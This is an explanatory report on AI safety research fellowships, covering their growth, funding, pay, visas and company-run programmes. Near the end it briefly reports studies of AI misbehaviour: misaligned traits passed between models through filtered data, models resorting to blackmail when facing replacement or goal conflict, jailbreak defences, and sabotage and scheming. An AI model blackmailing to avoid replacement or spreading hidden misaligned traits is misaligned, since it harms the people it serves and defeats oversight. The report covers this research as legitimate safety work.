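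For 2023, the organisers asked each fellow for three short reports, at the start, middle and end. The reports covered the goal, the plan and a "pre-mortem", in which fellows imagine that the project has failed and work out why. The programme ended with a public symposium that drew about 170 visitors. In *Retrospective*, Nora Ammann and Dušan Nešić were considerably more excited about the research than they had been the year before, and listed only one of the 18 projects as having no written work. They credited the reports and their own closer attention to output. But the fellows also averaged about three more years of research experience than the first cohort, and more experienced people tend to finish things, so it's hard to say how much the reports helped.

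The 2024 fellows were more senior again. PIBBSS reported that six of eight mentors rated the outcome at 7 out of 10 or above, and eight of nine said they were at least somewhat likely to mentor again. The 2022 mentors had answered a different question, so these ratings can't show whether results improved. The organisers cut the closing retreat for lack of money, and later decided that a clear ending had mattered more than they expected. They also saw a need for a closer-knit cohort, more help after the programme and more technical support for experiments.

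### Two projects, from question to result

Gabriel Weil, an assistant professor of law, joined the 2023 cohort with the question of how the law could make AI companies take the risk of extreme disasters into account. People injured by an AI system can sue the company responsible, and the prospect of paying should make companies careful. But a large enough disaster would cost more than any company owns or any insurer would cover.

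Suppose releasing a system carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of a catastrophe that costs $10 trillion. The expected cost is $100 million. But a company worth $100 billion could pay only a hundredth of the damage, so its own expected loss is just $1 million. The other $99 million falls on everyone else.

Weil proposed combining strict liability, under which a company pays whether or not it was careless, with punitive damages, which go beyond the victims' losses. In the example, a court could make the company pay for the catastrophe risk when the smaller accident happens. The accident has a 1 in 100 chance, so the extra damages would have to be $9.9 billion to make up the missing $99 million. The weak point is that the court would have to estimate the probability of a disaster that had never happened. The paper came out in 2024, and the news site Vox covered it. Weil later joined PIBBSS's board.

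Matthew Clarke came to the 2024 cohort from biomedical research and worked on sparse autoencoders, which split the activity inside a language model into many "features". Ideally, each feature stands for one concept, so that researchers can see what the model is representing. A convenient assumption is that the features are independent, in which case two features that are each active on 1% of words should be active together on about one word in 10,000.

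Clarke found instead that features followed a "heavy-tailed" pattern, in which a small number of combinations turned up together far more often than chance would predict. Some features may therefore make sense only as a group, and a researcher who interprets them one at a time could be misled.

Weil applied a tool from his own field to AI, as PIBBSS had hoped its fellows would. PIBBSS credited Clarke's scientific background with bringing rigour to the work, but doesn't claim that his knowledge of biology guided what he looked for. His result supports recruiting trained scientists, but he might have done as well with training in another science, such as chemistry.

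### Why it's harder to match mentors across fields

At PIBBSS, the fellow may know neuroscience and the mentor may know AI, and neither can easily judge an idea that combines the two. Matching therefore takes longer than at MATS, where most streams start from the mentor's agenda. Applicants for the latest round didn't need a project in mind. PIBBSS used up to three rounds of interviews to help them develop a proposal and find a mentor for it.

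The 2022 review gives the best evidence on which combinations work. Nine of the 18 projects dealt with the theory of agents, complex systems or the nature of minds, and about half of these gained momentum. A philosopher who studies rational choice already shares much of the vocabulary with a mentor in agent foundations. In another five projects, fellows tried to use ideas from fields such as evolutionary biology to make today's machine-learning systems safer. Mentors were less excited about these, and the fellows who did well tended to already know some machine learning.

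PIBBSS thought that these projects needed new vocabularies. A biologist who wants to use natural selection to explain how training shapes a neural network, for example, must first decide what corresponds to the organism, and ordinary training repeatedly adjusts one network, with no population of competing networks. A fellow who tried to use methods from neuroscience in 2023 similarly concluded that they "don't import one-to-one". The projects that were easiest to mentor were further from practical use, and the more practical ones went best for people who were less like outsiders. This is a problem for PIBBSS, which recruits from other fields, though five projects are too few to prove much.

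PIBBSS responded by teaching more machine learning and giving more weight to machine learning experience when choosing fellows for practical projects. It also found that some fellows hardly needed a mentor. One 2023 mentor said that meetings mostly consisted of the fellow reporting the week's findings and the mentor offering encouragement and contacts. That year a handful of fellows had no mentor at all. The organisers allowed this only if they liked the proposed research and had evidence that the person could work alone, and they thought the arrangement went well. Because mentors are so scarce, needing less mentoring is an advantage of choosing experienced people.

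### Recruiting established academics

By 2024, PIBBSS described its researchers as ranging from mid-PhD students to professors. It argued that other programmes mostly served people early in their careers, and that established academics could start and lead new lines of research. For example, Yevgeny Liokumovich, an assistant professor of mathematics at the University of Toronto, was a 2024 fellow and worked on singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how models such as neural networks learn. He now hopes to supervise students on related questions, which could bring more researchers into the field.

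The drawback is that professors have other obligations. PIBBSS had already recognized in 2022 that fellows with academic or professional commitments might give the project less time, or choose a topic that suited their careers better than it suited AI safety. Three months is also short for someone learning a new field.

PIBBSS added a longer programme alongside its three-month fellowship. In October 2023, it advertised six-month affiliateships with a full-time salary, which it could extend to a year or more. The first affiliates started in January 2024, and PIBBSS said it had five by April. It put the cost of an extra affiliate at about $50,000 for six months, and that of an extra fellow at $30,000 for three. Although an affiliate therefore cost slightly less per month, PIBBSS said in January 2025 that it would spend any additional donations on fellows first.

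Adam Shai is the affiliate PIBBSS mentions most. He had spent over a decade in neuroscience, most recently at Stanford, and brought an approach called computational mechanics to interpretability. It predicts what information a system must track internally to forecast what comes next. In 2024 Shai and his colleagues published evidence that small language models track this information in the predicted form. Like many people from theoretical backgrounds, he needed help with engineering, so PIBBSS paired him with Lucas Teixeira, who had worked as a research engineer at an AI company. PIBBSS says this greatly improved the experiments. Shai later founded Simplex, a research organisation, and took on MATS fellows of his own.

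Ryan Kidd of MATS gave PIBBSS $25,000 in September 2024 and explained why in a comment on its appeal for donations. He thought MATS was far from ideal for people who connect theory with experiments and sometimes start whole new approaches. He thought they needed a year or two to develop and, ideally, a programme that picked them for their own ideas. However, PIBBSS seemed to him to be moving from speculative research to mainstream interpretability, which he thought would be a mistake, and he wasn't sure it had the best way of choosing applicants. In its review of 2024, PIBBSS reported more work on present-day machine-learning systems and said that future cohorts needed a better balance of technical and theoretical research, which partly supports his concern about its direction.

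Leadership had also changed that summer. Ammann left to join a research programme on AI safety at ARIA, a British government agency, and Teixeira and Nešić took over, as she wrote in *New Executive Team and Board*.

### More money and a new name

Open Philanthropy granted PIBBSS $239,000 in March 2023, according to Longterm Wiki's *PIBBSS — AI Safety Summer Fellowship (2023)*. The 2024 fellowship relied on four other funders, including the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Kidd warned that year that the main AI safety funders had moved towards applied research, but in April 2025 Open Philanthropy recommended three grants to PIBBSS totalling $1,686,290, far more than before, according to Good Ventures' *PIBBSS — AI Safety Summer Fellowship (2025)*. Twenty extra fellows at $30,000 each would cost $600,000, so the money probably also paid for staff or for more than one cohort.

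For summer 2025, PIBBSS offered $300 to anyone who referred a successful applicant and reserved up to six places for research on cooperation between AI systems. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which had also supported the fellowship in 2024, funded these places. One of the 2024 fellows, Aron Vallinder, studied when groups of language-model agents develop stable cooperation in economic games, according to the foundation's *A Look At Our Recent Partnerships To Support Early-Career Researchers*.

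By January 2026 the organisation had renamed itself Principles of Intelligence, or PrincInt, though the fellowship is still called PIBBSS. PrincInt offered fellows $4,000 a month and help with housing for summer 2026 in London. It also advertised two-year postdoctoral posts at the Fields Institute, a mathematics centre in Toronto, to work on the mathematics of interpretability. PrincInt's *Affiliate Program* lists shorter affiliateships, which pay $6,000 to $10,000 a month but are temporarily closed to new people.

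PrincInt counts 73 alumni "placed in government, AI safety labs, and universities". The first three cohorts had 50 fellows in total, so 73 may be everyone who had finished by then. Many fellows came from universities, so a university placement doesn't necessarily mean they changed direction.

The first winter cohort, of about 20 people, is due to start in Cape Town in November 2026. Fellows will receive $3,000 a month plus accommodation, weekday meals and a return flight. PrincInt has already helped with a smaller programme there, a three-month fellowship on cooperative AI that AI Safety South Africa ran using PIBBSS's methods. It ended in April with ten fellows. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close* puts the acceptance rate at about 1 in 100, which would mean roughly 1,000 applicants.

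## Why did in-person fellowships multiply after 2023?

PIBBSS moved its fellowship to London in 2024, into an office it shared with other AI safety groups. Full-time fellowships have since become common, and someone who wanted to start one in January 2027 could apply to at least five. A few programmes are new, but much of the growth has come from older ones taking more people and running more often.

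### The programmes

LASR Labs began in London in 2023. Its fellows work in teams of three or four, and each team writes an academic paper over 13 weeks with one supervisor. Astra began in Berkeley in January 2024 with about 20 fellows. Constellation, a research centre and shared office, hosts Astra, and its *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream* lists the current cohort as running from September 2026 to February 2027. The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI) opened a fellowship next to Harvard in 2025.

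Pivotal, formerly called CHERI, is older. Its cohort is about 25 people, according to Häberli, Tilman and colleagues (2026), *Pivotal Research Fellowship applications are open (deadline May 3)*. GovAI's research fellows spend two weeks exploring AI governance before they choose a topic, according to its *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track*.

The table gives each programme's latest terms, in rough order of age. ERA's length and pay come from its *About the Fellowship*, and its size from a count of the people in *Our Summer 2026 Fellows*. CBAI's pay comes from a listing, *Summer Research Fellowship, AI Safety (Summer 2026)*, and its size from a third-party calendar, AI Safety Tracker's *CBAI Summer Research Fellowship 2026*. LASR's size is an estimate based on the five papers its teams wrote in 2024.

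| Programme | City | First cohort | Length | Fellows per cohort | Pay | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | Berkeley and London | 2021 | 12 weeks | 120 planned, summer 2026 | $6,400 a month | Technical safety, governance, biosecurity, founding organisations |
| ERA | Cambridge, England | 2021, as CERI | 10 weeks | 24, summer 2026 | £10,000 | Technical safety and governance |
| PIBBSS | London | 2022 | About 3 months | 12, summer 2024 | $4,000 a month | AI safety for researchers from other fields |
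| Pivotal | London | Before 2024 | 9 weeks, then 15 from January 2027 | About 25 | £6,000 or £8,000 for 9 weeks | Technical safety, governance, biosecurity |
| GovAI | London | By 2024 | 3 months | Not published | £12,000 | Governance |
| LASR Labs | London | 2023 | 13 weeks | About 15 to 20 | £15,000 | Technical safety |
| Astra (Constellation) | Berkeley | January 2024 | 5 months | About 20 in the first | $8,400 a month | Technical safety, strategy and governance |
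| CBAI | Cambridge, Massachusetts | 2025 | 9 weeks | 30, summer 2026 | $10,000 | Technical safety and governance |

These organisations started about five cohorts in 2023 and will have started at least 15 in 2026, excluding GovAI, whose early rounds are hard to date. MATS had 60 fellows in summer 2023 and made 126 offers for summer 2026, an increase more than twice the size of CBAI's whole summer cohort. Pivotal ran its fifth fellowship in early 2025 and had finished seven by April 2026. CBAI planned to double its cohort and quadruple its staff after one year, according to its job advertisement *Research Program Associate, AI Safety*.

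### More money and more applicants

Generous funding probably didn't start the growth. Money was scarcer when LASR and Astra started than in 2022, because FTX had since collapsed. As late as 2024, PIBBSS cut a retreat for lack of funds, and MATS told donors that it could take more fellows with more funding.

Increased funding fits the growth in 2025 better than the earlier growth. That year Open Philanthropy gave PIBBSS far more than before, CBAI launched, and Pivotal began running about two cohorts a year. Constellation (2025) announced the second Astra cohort that September, almost two years after advertising the first. But funders may have been responding to programmes that already had good applicants and a plan to expand, so the timing doesn't prove that the money came first.

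Pay has also risen. LASR offered £11,000 for summer 2026 (Nawab, 2026, *Apply to LASR Labs by March 30th!*) and now offers £15,000 for the cohort that starts in January. Pivotal paid £5,000 in early 2025 and at least £6,000 by 2026. MATS is raising its monthly stipend from $5,000 for the autumn 2026 cohort to $6,400 for the next. These programmes reject more than nine in ten applicants and could surely fill their places for less, so they are probably raising pay to attract the few people they most want. They can only do so if funders agree.

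The number of applicants also grew, but only after the first new programmes appeared. MATS had slightly fewer applicants for winter 2023–24, when Astra was also recruiting, than for the summer before, so a surge of rejected applicants can't have prompted LASR or Astra. Applications to MATS then doubled by winter 2025, shortly before CBAI launched and Astra returned.

Acceptance rates also make places look scarcer than they are, because many people apply to several programmes. Häberli and colleagues gave Pivotal's rate as around 3%, and the blogger yeedrag heard that ERA's was about 1%. If the same 1,000 people apply to five programmes that each take 30 of them, every programme has an acceptance rate of 3%, but there are 150 places for 1,000 people, or 15%. Real applicant pools overlap only in part, and the strongest applicants get several offers, so the true figure lies somewhere between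 the two.

Not every rejected applicant is qualified. MATS narrowly rejected 63 applicants in summer 2026, enough to fill two more CBAI cohorts but far fewer than the roughly 2,000 people who didn't get an offer.

### Offices, employers and alumni

Shared offices have made it much easier for new programmes in London to find workspace for their fellows. LASR and Pivotal both use the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), as did PIBBSS for a six-week residency in the mathematics of alignment in early 2026. In 2025, according to LASR Labs, the other occupants included Apollo Research, ARENA and MATS fellows on their extensions. A programme that rents desks there gets a working office where its fellows sit near experienced researchers.

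Constellation plays the same role in Berkeley and has more than 300 visitors a week. FAR Labs, also in Berkeley, has mattered less to fellowships, though a few MATS fellows have spent their extensions there.

Shared offices explain why so many of the programmes are in the same two cities. But an office isn't enough to produce a fellowship, since Constellation had one throughout the two years when Astra didn't run. Programmes don't need to share an office either, since ERA, GovAI and CBAI have their own.

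Employers who like to see people work before hiring them had a reason to support fellowships from the start. Michael Chen worked with METR during the first Astra cohort and joined its policy team straight afterwards. Constellation tells applicants in *Astra Fellowship* that it expects many fellows to join the organisations taking part. It also helps Anthropic and OpenAI run their own safety fellowships.

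In GovAI's applied track, outside organisations pitch the projects. According to GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track*, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, both pitched projects in summer 2026. An organisation that pitches a project can watch someone work on it for three months without hiring them. These pitches show that employers find fellowships useful, and some now give staff time to them, but there is little evidence that employers asked for the first ones.

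Alumni account for the least of this growth. MATS counts more than 30 initiatives founded by its alumni, but the best known, such as Apollo Research and Timaeus, are research organisations. There is no sign that former fellows founded any of the eight programmes in the table, although Ryan Kidd took part in the MATS pilot and went on to run MATS.

Alumni have done more as mentors. Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean first worked with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo through Astra, and the scenario they began there became *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast. They later co-founded the AI Futures Project, and four of its staff now mentor Astra fellows. Aryan Bhatt, another former fellow, runs a team at Redwood Research and also mentors Astra fellows. Former fellows may have made it easier for programmes to grow, even if they didn't start them.

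### What being in the same place adds

Fellows in London or Berkeley don't necessarily share an office with their mentors. Pivotal's mentors come from outside organisations and meet each fellow individually once a week. CBAI expects fellows whose mentors have a lab nearby to work there at least one day a week. Otherwise, fellows mostly see other fellows, staff and visitors each day.

Fellows seem to value the people around them. Many of those surveyed at MATS and ERA ranked the other fellows among the most valuable parts of the programme. Martín Soto, who now works at the UK's AI Security Institute, praised Astra for "endless conversations" with his mentor and everyone else at Constellation. Constellation chose his comment for an advertisement, so it doesn't show how common his experience was.

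Separate ratings of the place itself are rare. Pivotal's 15 fellows from 2024 rated their fellowship's overall value 9.17 out of 10 on average, and more recent fellows gave 8.8 for quality. These scores cover the whole fellowship, including the mentor, the stipend and the free lunches. Häberli and colleagues warned that satisfaction scores are easy to game and don't measure the impact of the research.

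Applicants' choices may be better evidence of how much being in person matters. When yeedrag had offers from both ERA and Astra, the deciding factor was wanting to return to Constellation and work in Berkeley. Both offers were in person, though, so the choice doesn't show how much worse a remote fellowship would have been.

### Remote and hybrid programmes

SPAR, the unpaid online programme, accepted about 18% of its applicants in autumn 2025. In MARS, run by the Cambridge AI Safety Hub, participants spend a week together in Britain and then work remotely. The summer 2026 round had more than 20 projects and held the shared week in Oxford (Cambridge AI Safety Hub, 2026). The remote part lasts eight to ten weeks, and *MARS V*, a third-party summary by Applied Adversarial Epistemics Tracker, puts the workload at 8 to 15 or more hours a week. The organisers pay for travel and lodging during the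 week in Britain.

Bringing fellows together for a week costs far less than housing them all summer, and it lets them keep a job or continue a degree. Cambridge AI Safety Hub's *Invitation to apply for the Mentorship for Alignment Researchers* was addressed to Purdue students in the United States and promised to fly out working professionals as well.

It's hard to use MARS or SPAR to test the value of working in person, because their participants also work fewer hours. Someone who spends 40 hours on the shared week and then 8 to 15 hours a week for eight to ten weeks does about 100 to 190 hours of research. A full-time fellow at ERA does about 400 in ten weeks. If the ERA fellow produces a better paper, the extra hours could be the whole reason.

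MATS allows a closer comparison because some of its fellows have worked full time from elsewhere. Its remote fellows in winter 2023–24 made fewer professional contacts than the others. But remote fellows may stay home because of family, a job or a visa problem, any of which could leave them less time to meet people. PIBBSS went from mostly remote to fully in person over three years, but its fellows' average experience also changed in that period, so its results don't settle the question either.

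Moving people is also expensive. LawAI, which runs a ten-week legal research fellowship in Cambridge, pays fellows £1,000 a week and a further £7,000 if they relocate, an increase of 70%. Even that may not make up for giving up a job or being away from children.

Most of the full-time programmes treat remote work as an exception. MATS considers it case by case for outstanding candidates, and Constellation rarely considers it. PIBBSS offered a remote option for its residency so that academics could keep their university posts.

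### Visas

Work permission rules limit who can attend in person. For its spring 2026 cohort, CBAI required fellows to already have permission to work in the United States, such as the temporary permission that some foreign students get. Tomasz, the developer from Kraków, would not have qualified. He could have joined MATS, which supports applicants for the J-1, an American visa for exchange visitors. Astra also accepts the J-1, and it takes foreign students whose universities approve the work.

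In Britain, GovAI can sponsor a temporary work visa for three months, LASR helps fellows use a government exchange scheme, and ERA offers visa support. The process still takes time, and GovAI warns successful applicants that during part of it they will have to stay in the country where they apply.

Visa rules may have helped London grow as a place for fellowships. MATS fellows spent their extensions there partly because Britain allowed longer stays. Astra now has a second base at LISA in London for fellows who live in the UK, but someone in Nairobi would need a visa for either base. PIBBSS's winter fellowship in Cape Town may be easier for some people in that position to reach.

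### Do the programmes compete?

The programmes have become more alike. When Constellation announced the first Astra cohort, an applicant asked how to choose between Astra and MATS. Someone from MATS recommended Astra to anyone mainly interested in AI governance, because MATS had no governance mentors that winter. Both programmes now offer governance as well as technical research.

MATS and Astra have shared mentors from the beginning. Buck Shlegeris, Ethan Perez, Evan Hubinger and Owain Evans signed up for both that winter, so some of Astra's mentors were already supervising MATS fellows. Dave Banerjee of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, is also an Astra mentor and interviewed yeedrag for ERA. Of the 34 strategy and governance mentors that Constellation lists, 13 work at Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of the fellowships. If mentors' time limits the number of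 places, a new programme adds fewer than it seems to, because it may take hours from another programme.

Applicants also have to choose one programme because the next cohorts overlap. LASR's starts on 11 January 2027, ERA's, GovAI's and Pivotal's on 18 January, and MATS's on 19 January. An applicant can still hold several offers for a few weeks, so the programmes they turn down have to call on their waiting lists late. One applicant, yeedrag, withdrew earlier, declining a final interview at LASR after accepting a place at Astra.

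Some people do one programme after another. At least six of ERA's 24 fellows in summer 2026 had already taken part in another fellowship or mentored research programme, including one with a doctorate who had completed both LASR and MATS. Three of the 30 people in ERA's *Our Summer 2025 Fellows* had done SPAR or ARENA, and another had been a fellow at GovAI. A beginner may well need both a part-time project and a full-time fellowship. A third fellowship is harder to justify for someone with a doctorate, unless they are changing subject, because the place could go to someone who hasn't done one.

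Organisers publicly recommend competing programmes. Pivotal recommended ERA to its own applicants in 2025, and LASR names MATS, PIBBSS, Pivotal and ERA as excellent alternatives. A programme with 30 good applicants for every place loses little by sending some elsewhere. It loses more if its first choices leave for a better stipend, and programmes seem to compete most on stipends. ERA, GovAI and LawAI all pay about £1,000 a week.

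LASR suits people who want to finish a paper in a team, but they must accept a place before they know the project, which yeedrag considered risky for anyone with a definite research interest. Pivotal advises applicants to look for a mentor whose research excites them. ERA and GovAI suit people who would rather develop their own idea. Astra has the longest main programme and helps fellows who want to start an organisation. Two technical fellows at different programmes might still work on the same question, with supervisors from the same employer.

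### Longer and more specialised programmes

Programmes have recently been getting longer as well as adding cohorts. ERA ran for eight weeks in early 2026, according to *Fellowship (Winter 2026)*, and will run for ten in early 2027. Tobias H announced on the forum LessWrong that Pivotal will go from nine weeks to 15. Astra's first cohort lasted about three months, and its current one lasts five.

Pivotal accepted about 90% of the people who applied for an extension in its last cohort before April 2026, which meant many of its fellows were already staying beyond nine weeks. A longer main programme means fellows don't have to apply again halfway through. But it takes up desks and mentors' time for longer, so an organisation with a fixed budget would have to take fewer people.

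Other new programmes cover a single subject. Pivotal ran its first Frontier Biodefense Fellowship from August to October 2026, on ways to detect, block and respond to dangerous pathogens once prevention has failed. ERA's *Announcing the AIxBiosecurity Research Fellowship* introduced an eight-week fellowship, run with the Cambridge Biosecurity Hub, on biological risks that AI makes worse. According to its *AI and Society Fellowship*, the Center for AI Safety held a fellowship in San Francisco from June to August 2026 and ended it with a workshop for outside academics.

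A specialised programme can recruit people who would never apply to a general one, such as virologists or lawyers, and can hire staff who understand the subject. But MATS, Pivotal and ERA all now offer biosecurity places, and Coefficient Giving staff mentor at both MATS and Pivotal. The three programmes could soon be competing for a much smaller group of mentors than the one technical fellowships share.

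By October 2026, no wave of closures or mergers had followed. All eight programmes in the table ran or recruited that year, and Astra, which had stopped for most of two years, was on its third cohort. The closest to a break-up was at Arcadia Impact, which handles enquiries for LASR. In July 2026, part of Arcadia became Generality Labs, a separate company that tests AI evaluations, with $4.4 million from Coefficient Giving. LASR stayed with Arcadia and opened applications for its next cohort.

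## What changes when an AI company runs the fellowship?

None of the eight programmes in the last table belongs to an AI company, though many of their mentors work for one. In late 2024 Anthropic announced its own fellowship. It planned a pilot for 10 to 15 people, who would work full time with its researchers for six months from March 2025.

Anthropic said its researchers had finished about a dozen projects with outside collaborators over the previous year, and concluded from them that talented newcomers could speed up its safety work whatever their previous experience. It mainly wanted mid-career engineers and other technical people who were interested in AI safety but unsure how to get into it.

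Anthropic has changed the length of its fellowship twice. It offered the cohort that started in October 2025 about two months, with four more if the collaboration was going well. In 2026 it moved to four months with a possible extension, and it now starts several cohorts a year. By autumn 2026 more than 200 people had taken part.

The selection process emphasises programming. In 2025 Anthropic gave applicants a 90-minute Python test, a 55-minute coding interview with no machine learning in it, and a five-hour take-home research project. The discussion of research ideas lasted 15 minutes. This suits a programme that hopes to teach research to experienced engineers, but it might put off someone with good ideas and average coding skills. Fellows must also already have the right to work in the United States, Britain or Canada, because Anthropic doesn't sponsor visas for them.

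### From a pitch to a paper

After Anthropic chooses a cohort, its mentors pitch projects, and each fellow picks one and develops it with the mentor. The 2025 cohort was due to do most of this in its first week. Pitching saves time because the mentor has already considered whether the question matters and whether a newcomer could answer it. Fellows work 40 hours a week for four months, about 700 hours in total, which should make a paper easier to finish than in a ten-week programme.

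For the pilot, Anthropic wanted every fellow to be first or joint first author of a research paper. It now asks for a public output "like a paper", which is easier to achieve.

Anthropic probably has practical reasons for keeping fellows mostly on public models and outside tools. Most fellows will leave after a few months, so giving each cohort access to unreleased models and internal code would be a security risk. Work on public models is also easier to publish in full, and other researchers can repeat it. The drawback is that fellows can't easily study things that only insiders see, such as how Anthropic trains its models.

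Subliminal learning is one of the best-known results. The fellows Alex Cloud and Minh Le worked on it with colleagues, and their mentors included Samuel Marks of Anthropic and Owain Evans from outside the company. The researchers had a "teacher" model that preferred owls generate sequences of numbers, then trained a "student" model on those sequences. The student came to prefer owls too, even though the numbers had nothing to do with owls.

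Anthropic reported that misaligned behaviour spreads in the same way, even after rigorous filtering of the data. This matters because developers often train new models on text that older ones generated. They can remove anything that looks harmful, but a bad trait might still get through in text that looks harmless. The effect occurs only when the model that generates the text and the model trained on it share a base model, the network from which developers make more specialised versions. Text from one company's model therefore shouldn't pass on traits this way to a model built on another company's. The risk is greater when a developer uses one version of its own model to train another.

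Other projects have helped Anthropic more directly. One fellow developed a way to block whole classes of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) after seeing only a handful of examples. Anthropic made this a key part of ASL-3, its stricter protections for more dangerous models.

### Have the results got worse?

Anthropic's published figures on fellows' results seem to have fallen during 2026.

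| When Anthropic gave the figures | Papers | Jobs at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| For applications due in January 2026 | Over 80% produced papers | Over 40% received a full-time offer |
| Mid-2026 | Over 80% produced papers in "one of our earlier cohorts" | 25–50% received a full-time offer |
| Autumn 2026 | Over 65% have published work | Over 35% joined full time |

The paper figures cover different groups of people. The first one probably describes mostly the pilot, because any extensions from the October 2025 cohort still had months to run when Anthropic published it. Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* attributes it to the first cohort. The autumn figure seems to cover everyone, including people who had only recently finished. Suppose 120 of 150 earlier fellows (80%) have published, along with 12 of the 50 who finished recently. The overall rate is then 66%, even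 if the recent group eventually reaches 80% too.

The definitions also differ, since a fellow whose paper is still under review at a conference has produced a paper but may not have published it.

The job figures first counted fellows who got offers, and later counted those who joined. If 40% of fellows get an offer and seven in eight accept, 35% join, so both figures could describe the same cohort. The early rate is also unreliable because the numbers are small. In a pilot of 12 people, one more offer would raise it by about eight percentage points.

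The decline could still be real. The programme has grown so quickly that it may have admitted weaker fellows or run short of good mentors, and Anthropic may have fewer vacancies per fellow. Anthropic could settle the question by reporting offers and hires for each cohort a year after it ended.

Even a steady conversion rate would need to be interpreted carefully. Anthropic looks for fellows who are "interested in a full-time role at Anthropic", so it has already screened out many people who would turn down an offer.

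### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI (2026) announced a Safety Fellowship in April, to run from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027. It closely resembles Anthropic's programme. Both use Constellation's offices in Berkeley and allow remote work. Both expect a public piece of research, though OpenAI also suggests a dataset or a benchmark (a standard test for comparing models). The stipend is the same as Anthropic's for 2026, according to Exame's *OpenAI lança programa de bolsas para engenheiros e pesquisadores* (2026). OpenAI gives fellows credits to use its models but no access to its internal systems. It didn't mention jobs afterwards in its announcement.

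OpenAI's Residency is much older and covers AI research in general. Its first residents were due to start in April 2022. When OpenAI introduced the Residency, it had already hired more than 20 people full-time through earlier mentorship programmes. Residents are employees for six months and work inside research teams.

OpenAI's Residency takes people from fields such as physics and neuroscience. Fortune's *OpenAI is betting millions on building AI talent from the ground up* (2025) reports that Jackie Hehir, who manages the program, said residents aren't staff of other AI labs or people seeking doctorates in machine learning. OpenAI promises full-time offers to residents who perform well, according to its answers to applicants on Granted AI, a site that lists funding opportunities. None of the fellowships promises this.

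Google DeepMind's safety researchers take on fellows through MATS. MATS's *Google DeepMind* describes a London stream whose mentors include Victoria Krakovna, who studies whether models scheme. Fellows choose from a long list of projects, such as building a dataset for testing ways to stop a model from sabotaging decisions. The company's researchers supply the questions, as at Anthropic, but MATS runs the programme.

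| Programme | Relationship with the company | Pay | Access | Job afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Fellows, safety track | Outside collaborators; another firm employed the October 2025 cohort | $3,850 a week in 2026 | Mostly public models and tools | Possible, no guarantee |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | Outside researchers | $3,850 a week | Credits for OpenAI's models, no internal systems | None mentioned |
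| OpenAI Residency | Employees | $220,000 a year | Work inside research teams | Offers to those who perform well |
| Google DeepMind stream at MATS | MATS fellows | MATS stipend, $5,000 a month in autumn 2026 | Depends on the project | None promised |

At an annual rate, $3,850 a week is about $200,000, so the two companies' safety fellows earn nearly as much as the residents. The residents' main advantages are that they work inside the company and have a much clearer route to a permanent job. The company fellowships also pay about twice as much as Astra, so an applicant who would prefer an independent programme may have to give up a lot of money.

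Some people doubted OpenAI's motives. It announced its fellowship hours after The New Yorker reported that the company had dissolved two safety teams, and Ronan Farrow, who co-wrote the article, pointed out the timing. The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026) observed that the programme keeps safety research at a distance from the company and does nothing to restore the internal teams.

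The timing is weak evidence. OpenAI can't have designed a fellowship and arranged office space in a few hours, though it may have known the article was coming and chosen the day accordingly. The point about internal teams is stronger. OpenAI had also disbanded a third team, Mission Alignment, that February. Fellows without access to internal systems can't check a model before the company decides whether to release it. They can still do useful research, but they can't replace employees whose job is to raise concerns inside the company.

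### Who chooses the questions?

OpenAI calls its fellows' research "independent". The fellows work outside the company, but OpenAI chose the priority areas and provides the mentors. Anthropic's fellows can choose a project and reshape it, but the company's researchers decide which projects to offer. A mentor is unlikely to propose a study of whether Anthropic released a model too early or kept its promises about testing, and fellows couldn't easily do that research with public tools.

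The company also decides whether to extend a fellowship and whether to offer a job. Even if nobody at Anthropic discourages criticism, a fellow who hopes to work there has a reason to keep quiet. A MATS fellow with an Anthropic mentor feels some of this pressure too, but MATS decides on extensions, so a fellow who criticizes Anthropic still has some chance of continuing.

Fellows at Anthropic have published some findings that are awkward for the company. Their project on agentic misalignment tested 16 leading models, including Anthropic's Claude, in simulated companies where the models could send emails and read sensitive information. Some models faced replacement, and others had goals that conflicted with their company's. Models from several developers resorted to harmful behaviour, including blackmail. Anthropic still uses the project to advertise the fellowship, so it evidently tolerates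 unfavourable findings about Claude.

However, the project made competitors' models look bad and supported Anthropic's long-standing argument that advanced AI could be dangerous. A paper that criticised only Anthropic would be a harder test. It would also help to know how often the company has asked fellows to change or withhold a result, and how often fellows have dropped a project because they expected it to object.

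The newer track in economics and policy carries a greater risk of bias. A study of how many jobs AI will replace, or how strictly governments should regulate it, could easily affect a company's profits, which a study of how language models represent concepts will rarely do. Anthropic is now recruiting for the economics and policy track, which starts in January 2027, and calls the participants Anthropic Institute Fellows.

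Anthropic could reduce the problem by giving each of these fellows a second mentor from outside the company, as the subliminal learning project had, or by letting an outside body decide on extensions. Fellows would also be freer to criticise the company if it promised in writing that they could publish without its approval.

### Tracks beyond safety

The pilot covered only AI safety. For applications due in January 2026, Anthropic advertised a separate track in AI security, which includes work on how models could help hackers or defend against them. By the middle of the year there were five tracks, which USC's engineering school advertised to its students in September (USC Viterbi, 2026). The newer ones cover economics, machine-learning systems and performance, and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trying tasks and getting a score.

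The stated purpose also changed. In the January advertisement, Anthropic wanted to "accelerate AI safety research and foster research talent". In the later one, for the reinforcement learning track, it wanted to "foster AI research and engineering talent".

Reinforcement learning fellows may build environments, which are practice tasks with a way of scoring the model's attempts. Some environments would teach Claude to behave more safely. Others would improve its abilities in the fellow's own area of expertise, which makes the product better but may have nothing to do with safety. Fellows may also study how models generalise from their training, which matters for both safety and capabilities.

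Constellation supports the fellows who work on safety and security, while Anthropic directly supports those on what it calls "capabilities-focused projects". Anthropic says it is working to separate the applications, but for now it considers candidates for every track by default, though they can state a preference. As a result, someone who applies because they are worried about AI could be offered a capabilities project.

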